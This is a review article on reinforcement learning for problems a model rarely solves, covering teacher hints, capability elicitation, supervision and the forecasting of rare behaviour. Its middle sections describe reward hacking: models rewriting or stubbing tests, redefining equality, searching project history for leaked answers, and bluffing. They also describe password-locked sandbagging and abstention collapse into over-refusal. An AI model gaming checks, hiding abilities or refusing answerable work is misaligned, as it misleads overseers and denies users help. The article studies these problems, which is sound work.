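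They applied this to about 1,250 problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and got at least one usable new problem from 74.7% of them. Simply asking a stronger model for variations produced a usable problem for only 43.8%. After training on the new problems, the model solved 25.0% of the original 1,250 at least once in eight attempts, with no help in the prompt. The baseline is 9.5% rather than zero, because the untrained model solved that many in a fresh set of eight attempts. Training on the stronger model's variations instead did nearly as well, at 23.2%.

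Much of the broader gain came from solving problems in fewer tokens. Training limited each answer to 16,000 tokens. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the trained model led the starting model by 8.3 points at that limit but by only 1.5 points at 32,000 tokens. The lead at 32,000 tokens was larger on 47 harder competition problems, where the trained model scored 27.1% and the starting model 16.2%. This suggests the trained model also learned something a longer answer limit could not provide.

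The procedure discards any problem that none of the stronger models can solve. From the rest, it produces lessons the model can use on its own, but the model still failed to solve three quarters of the original hard problems in eight attempts.

### Combining answers the model already trusts

A model can also build its own lessons, without a stronger model or a full solution, if someone knows how to split a large problem into small ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer each part separately, combines the answers with a fixed rule, and trains the model to solve the whole problem in one go.

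In one experiment, researchers started with a small model that could add numbers of three to seven digits. To label longer sums, they split the numbers into blocks, had the model add each block and joined the results. Joining fails when a block produces a carry. For example, splitting 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 and 60 + 45 gives 33 and 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405. When the researchers removed such cases, the model reached 80% accuracy on 23-digit sums after eight rounds. With those cases left in, it reached 11%. When the model labelled whole sums directly, its accuracy stayed at zero.

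The same approach can prepare a model for RLVR. Using string functions like those in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, Shin and colleagues trained a small model on chains of one and two functions, then ran GRPO on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer in 80 million tokens of training. They then tried fine-tuning the model before GRPO on 512 five-function chains that it had solved one step at a time. Only 77% of these labels were correct, but GRPO then raised accuracy to 19.2% with half as many tokens. The model answered the full chains without anyone splitting them into steps, so the gain remained after the help ended.

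The warm-up mattered much less where GRPO could already make progress. On Python programs that combined three functions, a model reached 55.6% with the warm-up and 54.3% without it, although the run without it used twice as many tokens. A warm-up may mainly help by producing the first few successes. It also requires a reliable way to divide the problem and combine the answers, which Shin and colleagues supplied themselves. The hardest part of an unfamiliar proof may be finding the right way to divide it.

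### Training on the test problem itself

Some systems keep training after they receive the problem they have to solve. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the computer-checked language Lean, does this for its hardest problems. AlphaProof generates a very large number of variants of the problem and trains on them, with Lean checking every proof. Some variants are easier than the original, so they can provide rewards before the original does. With several days of computation, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

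*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a single problem with a graded score, such as the speed of a program or the tightness of a mathematical bound. Like partial credit in DELTA, the graded score lets the model learn from imperfect attempts. The method favours finding one excellent solution over raising the average score, because one is enough. With gpt-oss-120b, it set new records on several problems, including Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets of numbers.

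Whether the gain lasts matters little here, because the aim is to produce a solution and the developer can discard the trained model afterwards. Both methods work without an existing solution, but they need a proof checker or a meaningful score, and variants or small improvements that lead towards the goal.

### Do these gains refute the sharpening view?

Yue and colleagues' claim is about RLVR in which a model learns only from its own unaided attempts. A teacher's solution can contain steps the model would almost never have sampled, so learning from it does not contradict that claim. Cai and colleagues' results fit with Yue and colleagues' distillation experiment, in which a stronger model's answers raised coverage.

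The GRPO stage of the teacher-guided method may still only be sharpening. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions changes which answers the model can produce, and GRPO could then just make the new ones more frequent. Testing this would require measuring pass@256 before fine-tuning, after it, and again after GRPO. An increase in the last step would be evidence that RLVR itself had extended the model's abilities. Cai and colleagues compare the starting model with the finished one and have no run with the teacher's solutions alone, so their results can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of GRPO.

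Hints and prefixes are harder to classify because the model writes the rewarded text itself. GRPO only sharpens what the model can already do on the hinted prompt, but the result can be extension on the plain prompt, because the hint supplied the missing information and the model learned to solve the problem without the hint. If the model can't reach a correct answer even from a long prefix, there is still no success to reinforce.

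These experiments show that models can, in many cases, learn from problems they never solve on their own, if something else produces the first successes. That help is difficult to find for problems that no person or stronger model has solved, because most methods that use a teacher or a reference solution stop working. The remaining options are easier related problems, graded scores and rules for combining smaller answers.

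## What do models learn when only faulty answers earn the reward?

A mistake in the verifier can also produce the first rewarded answers on a hard prompt. GRPO reinforces whatever earned the reward, so the model may learn to exploit the mistake instead of learning the task, which is called reward hacking. The risk is especially high on hard prompts because the model produces so few correct solutions for GRPO to reinforce instead.

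### How a shortcut crowds out a solution

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1 of every 10,000 attempts. In 1 of every 100, it writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. With groups of 16 rollouts, the two kinds of success compare as follows:

| | Real solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt | 0.01% | 1% |
| Groups with at least one | 0.16% | 14.9% |
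| Expected number in 1,000 groups | 1.6 | 160 |

The verifier gives correct solutions and exploits the same reward of 1. The only success in a group therefore gets the same advantage whether it is a correct solution or an exploit, and exploits receive about 99% of the reinforcement. With a sound verifier, 99.8% of the groups would have given no signal. On an easier problem that the model solves half the time, the same exploit would make up only 2% of the successes.

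In a toy model, the policy chooses between a solution, an exploit and a failure, each with its own adjustable score, and training follows the average gradient exactly. By the time the exploit rate reaches 50%, the solution rate has risen from 0.01% to only 0.05%. When the exploit rate reaches 99%, the solution rate is back at 0.01%. About 85% of groups then contain only rewarded answers, so the prompt produces few further updates that could correct the habit. In a real model, solutions and exploits share weights, which could make the outcome better or worse.

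Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed this competition in GRPO runs on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. They gave two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters write access to the function that tested their code, but never prompted them to use it. At first the models often rewrote the tests and still failed, because the new tests included cases their code could not pass. From about step 10 they mostly tried to solve the problems. Few attempts succeeded, and from about step 25 the models went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with print statements that always pass.

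Two further experiments suggest that the models switch to hacking because they have too few real successes to learn from. Given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other, which solved fewer, still switched to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models switched sooner.

A model that learns a shortcut may perform poorly without it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems in which each problem's question number was its correct answer. The model's reward rose above that of a model trained on clean data, but it did badly when the number was missing or misleading.

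### When the two answers pay differently

A model can learn a shortcut instead of a real solution even when the shortcut earns less. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could earn a reward r by answering "buggy" and giving an input on which the function failed. Answering "correct" always earned a smaller reward b, even when the function was buggy.

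If a fraction p of the model's counterexamples work, an honest attempt earns pr on average, so GRPO favours honesty on these functions when pr is greater than b. Before training, one 3-billion-parameter model called 66% of buggy functions buggy. When pr was 0.95 times b, that share fell to zero within 20 steps. When pr was twice b, the share ended at 74%. At three times b it reached 93%, but the model then called only 45% of correct functions correct, down from 80% before training.

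Under the rule, the problem is hard to fix by raising the reward for real solutions. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a verified answer would have to earn more than 10,000 times the reward of a bluff.

Training can change the outcome by raising p. On a logic task with pr at 0.95 times b, all four runs with a working checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered. Four comparison runs rewarded honest answers at random, whether or not they were valid, with the same average reward at the start. All four collapsed into bluffing. Honest attempts can therefore improve enough to earn more than bluffing, provided the model doesn't stop making them first. Recovery is least likely on the hardest prompts, where the model has few successes to learn from.

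### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

Shortcuts also appear in models that developers have finished training. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a general rule that explained the labels. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. But a model could instead list the eastbound trains by name, and a verifier that only checks the labels would accept the list.

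To detect this, the researchers checked each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars, which breaks a list of old names but not a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. Some shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules but named specific cars.

The benchmark has four difficulty tiers of 250 tasks each. These are the shortcut counts for some of the models, with the share of the hardest tasks that each solved properly:

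| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

Across all the models, about 92% of the shortcuts were in the medium and hard tiers. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of them, but without it the share in those tiers rises to 97%.

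Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the eight models they class as trained without RLVR, and they conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with it. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, which weakens the comparison. OLMo 3.1 allows a closer comparison because it had the same training as OLMo 3 with a longer RLVR stage. It took 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, which suggests that more RLVR can lead to shortcuts, but this is only one pair of models.

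The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and one with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the original check, scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the difference stayed near zero. The weak verifier therefore caused the shortcuts in this experiment, which covered only one model and one type of task.

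### Impossible tasks and leaked answers

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, which left no honest way to pass. They told models to follow the instructions and stop if the tests were wrong, so any model that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with a similar change. Models edited the tests, wrote special cases for them, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison succeeded.

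These tests measure the behaviour of finished models, so they don't show where it came from. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of training by applying reinforcement learning to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that it could hack. On impossible versions of short programming problems, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. They first trained some versions of the model to follow a set of principles, including never gaming an evaluation, but these versions still learned to hack.

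Training environments can also leak the answer by accident. Developers often build coding tasks by restoring a real project to its state before someone fixed a bug, but the fix may remain in the project's history. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found such fixes during training or copied working code from other folders. The developers removed these copies and protected the test files.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) checked whether recent models look for leaks even when there are none. On 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as Linux, nearly every model searched for the answer in the project's history or elsewhere on the computer. They usually started after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models did so on harder tasks. Gui argues that the models learned this in leaky training environments. That explanation fits *Maco-RL*, but records of finished models can't establish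 it. The count of attempts may include some innocent behaviour, since Gui treats listing standard system folders as an attempt to cheat.

### Does reward hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, hacking spread only a little to other kinds of task. After training, gpt-oss-20b cheated slightly more on impossible tasks from real software projects and on written exercises with an exploitable grading rule. The models trained on principles gamed the written exercises less than gpt-oss-20b did, even after learning to hack code.

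In some work cited by Wu and Tang, including Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, hacking also escalated into broader misalignment, such as deceptive behaviour that persisted after training. One possible remedy is to teach the model that hacking is acceptable, so that it does not associate hacking with being a bad actor. Khursheed and colleagues report that Jose and Stastny tried this with training documents in a 2026 study, but that it did not prevent the wider misalignment once a model had learned to hack. The effects of hacking therefore seem to spread further in some experiments than in others, and nobody has yet isolated which differences in training are responsible.

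### What makes shortcuts less common?

More capable models sometimes take fewer shortcuts. GPT-5 took four shortcuts in Helff and colleagues' tests, while GPT-5 mini took 83 at its highest effort. GPT-5 solved slightly more of the hard tasks, but that explains little of the difference. Of the hard tasks each model failed to solve properly, GPT-5 took a shortcut on less than 1% and GPT-5 mini on about 42%.

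Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. Greater ability makes honest success more likely when a task has a solution, but otherwise it can only help a model find a way to cheat. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating while making models more capable.

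Instructions also strongly affect how often models cheat. On impossible versions of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the software projects, letting it end the task and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

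Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance and stopped models from editing them, though models could still write special cases to pass them. Stricter checking, by renaming objects or rewarding only correct steps, removes the reward for a shortcut but doesn't make the problem easier, so if the model still can't solve it, the group of answers again provides no training signal.

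### Why models stop saying "I don't know"

Guessing is the simplest shortcut. Under the usual reward, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. "I don't know" therefore gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer if the group contains at least one correct answer, and an advantage of zero if it contains none. Training never rewards "I don't know" and often penalises it.

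In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect using problems with no valid answer, such as word problems missing a necessary fact. They trained with PPO, under which "I don't know" also scores below average whenever the model has some chance of being right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

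The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" on those. The table compares this with ordinary training:

| Model | Unanswerable problems refused | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

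Accuracy on the other four mathematics benchmarks mostly fell by five points or less. The smallest model did not learn to refuse unless at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

The method also worked on factual questions with no answer, raising Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1% to 94%. But Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so some of this increase could come from a tendency to refuse those too. Their reward teaches a narrower skill than knowing one's limits, because "I don't know" still earns nothing on a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model.

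### Does rewarding abstention help?

To handle those problems, developers can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a mistake. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1. A group of rollouts with no correct answer can then provide a training signal, because any that abstained score higher than the wrong answers.

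On hard prompts, abstaining then becomes the reliable option and can replace attempts, just as an exploit can. A model that abstains 99% of the time will produce correct solutions a hundred times less often, so GRPO will have even fewer to reinforce.

The habit of refusing can also spread to questions the model could answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can drift towards refusing everything when its average accuracy is below the threshold and its decisions on different prompts share parameters. The average reward meanwhile rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it weakens at the same rate as the reward gradient. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took fewer than ten updates to stop answering questions it could still solve.

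Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, causes another problem. If 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. The model then effectively learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 so that it would answer only above 82%.

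Bottman and Oblomkov's results on grade-school mathematics fit the predicted threshold fairly well. Their model got 70% of its answers right, so abstaining should earn more than answering once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.3. With a penalty of roughly 9, the model stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of roughly 2.9, it kept answering in a single run, possibly because its accuracy improved in time.

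Some newer methods adjust the reward to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a larger reward for refusing when the model's estimated chance of success is low, and adjusts that reward during training to prevent collapse. *KARL* (2026) notes that earlier methods that explicitly reward abstaining reduce false answers, but make models refuse too often and lower their overall accuracy.

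Che and colleagues propose that the model should always answer during training and also report how confident it is. It earns one reward for being correct and a second for accurate confidence, 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Developers can then withhold low-confidence answers after training. In Che and colleagues' language-model tests, the method improved accuracy and calibration, and the models answered more questions. The model also keeps attempting hard problems during training, so GRPO can still reinforce a rare correct solution.

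## Does failure in training show that a model lacks an ability?

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on a dangerous task before releasing it, to see whether training can bring out an ability that ordinary testing missed. If the reward rises and the solutions are genuine, training can bring out the ability. If the reward stays at zero, the model may lack the ability. The reward could also stay at zero because the model never happened to sample a successful solution, because a fault in the setup kept it from earning reward, or because it held back solutions it could have produced.

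### What 5,000 failures rule out

At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance (0.9999^5,000) that 5,000 rollouts contain no successes. An evaluator would need about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking it equally likely that the model can't do the task at all and that it has one particular low pass rate. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the ability is absent after 5,000 failures:

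| Pass rate if the ability is present | Chance that all 5,000 rollouts fail | Probability that the ability is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 51% |

The flat curve is strong evidence against a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 but almost no evidence against one of 1 in 100,000. Such low rates still matter because someone else may train for longer. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million rollouts, enough for roughly 50 successes at an average pass rate of 1 in 100,000.

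A reward curve can also look flat after the model's first successes. One success in 5,000 rollouts gives an average reward of 0.0002, which is too small to see on a plot. Since success rates sometimes jump only after hundreds of steps near zero, an evaluator should count individual successes and report when the run stopped.

In *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), very rare successes may have determined whether training worked. Qu taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add three to the first digit. The models carried out each operation almost perfectly but had never practised combining them. With 64 attempts per problem, none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two. After GRPO, the two Qwen models remained at zero, but the third model, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average pass@1 of 48% over three runs.

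Qu went back to Gemma's logs and found that, before GRPO, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those 6 exactly once, its pass rate was about 1 in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail is about 64%.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can also end differently. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied GRPO to a 1-billion-parameter model at several points during its pretraining. On some early versions, training improved the model's performance on grade-school mathematics with some seeds but not others. An evaluator who ran only a failed seed would have underestimated what the model could learn.

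### When the setup is at fault

A badly chosen reward can hide an ability the model already has. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory, without any written reasoning. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference, accuracy on one question set rose by 13 to 16 percentage points. When the reward required an exact match with the reference text, accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. Exact matching gave no reward to correct answers that were worded differently, so the small gain was due more to the check than to the models' abilities.

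Refusals cause a similar problem in tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that declines every request scores zero however capable it is. Evaluators therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run an autonomous influence campaign, while the ordinary version refused. Only the helpful-only result is evidence about ability, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

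Truncated instructions, broken tools and tight token limits can also make a capable model score zero. Reading the failed rollouts will reveal many of these faults. An evaluator can then run the whole procedure on a model known to have the ability. If that model fails too, another model's failure under the same procedure doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study, and a search for egregious failures that the evaluator can fix. Researchers at the institute also report negative results so that colleagues can learn from elicitation methods that did not work.

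Compute limits need reporting as well. In mid-2026, AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute wants people to interpret every estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the compute budget used to produce it.

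### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI used RL-based elicitation before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are public, so in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried beforehand to do what an attacker might do. They assumed the attacker had strong technical knowledge and a computing budget of millions of dollars.

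The researchers first used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The trained model still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks that required a longer chain of steps, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints.

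The zero scores on the networks are weaker evidence of a missing ability than they seem. Wallace and colleagues used the networks only for testing, so the scores don't show what training directly on such tasks would achieve. The study's confidence intervals are for 12 attempts per task, and if each network also got 12, a true pass rate of 22% on any one of them would be consistent with no successes. Many of the failures came from general problems, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Better software around the model might fix some of these, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs was simple.

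The researchers also fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, and had it choose the best of several possible next actions at each step. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They extended the pass@k curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

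OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. The evidence supports this conclusion for what a large, competent effort achieved in 2025. It can't establish an upper limit on the model's ability, because the training data covered few skills and included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

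### What examples and partial credit add

Supervised examples can test for an ability that reinforcement learning fails to bring out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance. Each model performed well when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

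On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Reinforcement learning also recovered most of it in many cases, but Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good examples. Such examples may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

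Qu's experiment shows how a few examples can change the outcome of later reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@1 before and after GRPO for the models that knew both operations:

| Examples of combined operations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

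An evaluator who gave the two Qwen models no examples would have concluded that they could not learn the task, but a hundred examples were enough for them to learn it.

But examples can also teach an ability that the model lacked. Qu trained other models on the first operation only. After 100 examples of combinations, GRPO still left their pass@1 at zero, but after 300 it raised it to between 17% and 40%. These models still failed almost every time when asked to perform the second operation by itself, so testing the parts of a task separately can miss a skill that the model uses only in combination.

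How widely the improvement spreads is one sign of whether training taught the model an ability or unlocked one it already had. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples of one kind of problem could unlock good performance on other kinds, which a handful of examples could hardly have taught from scratch. The distinction may not matter much for a decision about releasing weights. If an attacker could get the same 300 examples, the developer should count the resulting ability either way.

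Partial credit can also bring out an ability that an all-or-nothing reward does not, as it did on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. If the partial score rises but full solutions never appear, the evaluator still learns that the model can do part of the task. Partial credit needs a sensible way to score incomplete work, and a model can exploit a poorly designed scoring method.

Qu proposes a related test that needs no training. The evaluator gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it solves the rest. If a short beginning raises the success rate sharply, the model probably has trouble planning or starting the solution rather than carrying out the steps. The hints in OpenAI's network tests give similar information, though less precisely.

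### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare success without waiting for one to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a small test to predict whether a model would give dangerous information to any of a much larger number of users. In most of their experiments, they chose a specific harmful output in advance and calculated the probability the model assigned to it. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure a probability of one in a million without a million samples.

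The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten queries with the highest scores. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The method fits that line to the ten queries and extends it to higher scores.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. The forecast minimum is then about 0.2% for the top 1 in 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the top 1 in 100,000.

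Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten. Across all their settings for this test, 72% did. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and they assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harmful output for each query in a sample, then also uses extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries.

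These methods could help explain a flat reward curve, because training can start from the prompts with the highest pass rates. A forecast might show that a larger set of prompts would probably include a few the model can sometimes solve. But a difficult problem has many correct solutions, most of them long, and the probability of any one is far below the pass rate, so the evaluator would usually have to estimate the pass rate by sampling. The forecasts also describe a fixed model, while training changes the model and can make extremely rare solutions likely.

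### Can sampling predict what training will bring out?

If RLVR only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, an evaluator could test for an ability without training the model. Any ability that training could bring out would already appear in a large enough sample of the starting model's answers.

There is good evidence that sampling a model before reinforcement learning predicts its overall results afterwards. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many versions of a Llama and a Mistral model, then trained them with GRPO. They ranked the versions after GRPO by average single-attempt accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. This ranking had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with the ranking by pass@64 before GRPO, and 0.69 to 0.78 with the ranking by pass@1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that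 versions with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards.

These correlations help a developer choose which model to train, but they don't show that a particular problem the model fails in all 64 attempts will stay unsolved.

Yang and colleagues took questions that were not in the training set and that the starting model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. They then drew 128 random samples per question from the starting model. After training, the model answered about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, about 84% of those with at least 65, and 6% to 13% of those with none. With 256 attempts per question, the starting model nearly caught up with the trained one, which suggests that it could already produce most of the missing answers, but only rarely.

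Questions that the model got wrong in all 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from training on the full dataset. An evaluator who dismissed these questions as impossible would have discarded some of the most useful training data.

Some apparent evidence against the prediction comes from tests with few attempts per task. *KARL* (the paper on a document-search agent, not the abstention method of the same name) reports that its agent scored higher with two attempts after training than the starting model did with 16, and concludes that training taught it something new. But training could produce the same result by raising the pass rate on tasks the model could already sometimes solve. A model with a 5% pass rate on a task has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model with a 60% pass rate has an 84%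 chance in two. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applying GRPO directly to a partly pretrained model raised pass@32 as well as pass@1, but 32 attempts are also too few to rule out sharpening.

The stronger counterexamples come from tasks that researchers invented. Sun and colleagues' model failed 12,800 attempts before it learned their factory puzzles, and Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to solve string problems that it had failed 1,024 times each. More attempts might have produced a success, but an evaluator who stopped at either number would have wrongly predicted that the model could not learn the task.

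Success in a large sample is useful evidence that training could make an ability reliable, though Chen and colleagues' slow-learning prompts show that it doesn't guarantee this. Failure is much weaker evidence that training wouldn't work, especially when the planned training run would use far more rollouts than the test, or would add examples, hints or partial credit.

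## How can people supervise work that is too hard to reward reliably?

Training on a hard task can fail because the model never produces a good answer, or because nobody can tell its good answers from bad ones. Most RLVR experiments avoid the second problem by using tasks with known answers, unit tests or exact rules.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if people can verify success, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture show a bus, but anyone can see whether it does. Supervision becomes hard when human judgement is systematically wrong, as it may be when researchers decide what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future model.

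More attempts help a model that rarely succeeds, but they don't make up for a poor judge. On a hard task, the judge can accept far more wrong answers than right ones, just as exploits can outnumber real solutions.

### Critics can't learn from flaws they never find

Training another model to find the flaws brings back the original problem. Suppose a critic finds a subtle flaw in a proof once in 1,000 attempts and is rewarded only for naming the real flaw. A group of 16 critiques has a 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%, chance of containing at least one success. In the other 98.4% of groups, every critique scores zero, so the critic learns nothing about the flaw from GRPO. On average, the trainer needs about 63 groups, or 1,000 critiques, to get one group with a training signal.

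A looser reward hides the difficulty without removing it. If the critic is rewarded for any verdict of "flawed" and guesses that verdict half the time, almost every group contains both rewarded and unrewarded critiques. But only about 1 in 500 rewarded critiques identifies the flaw, so training mostly makes the critic more likely to answer "flawed".

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a grader for written proofs. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs. The grader could therefore earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it described did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The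 average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

They then used the grader to reward a model for writing proofs. With a large search at test time, the final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed the proofs, so the score is good evidence that a trained grader can support learning on competition problems where checking a final answer is not enough.

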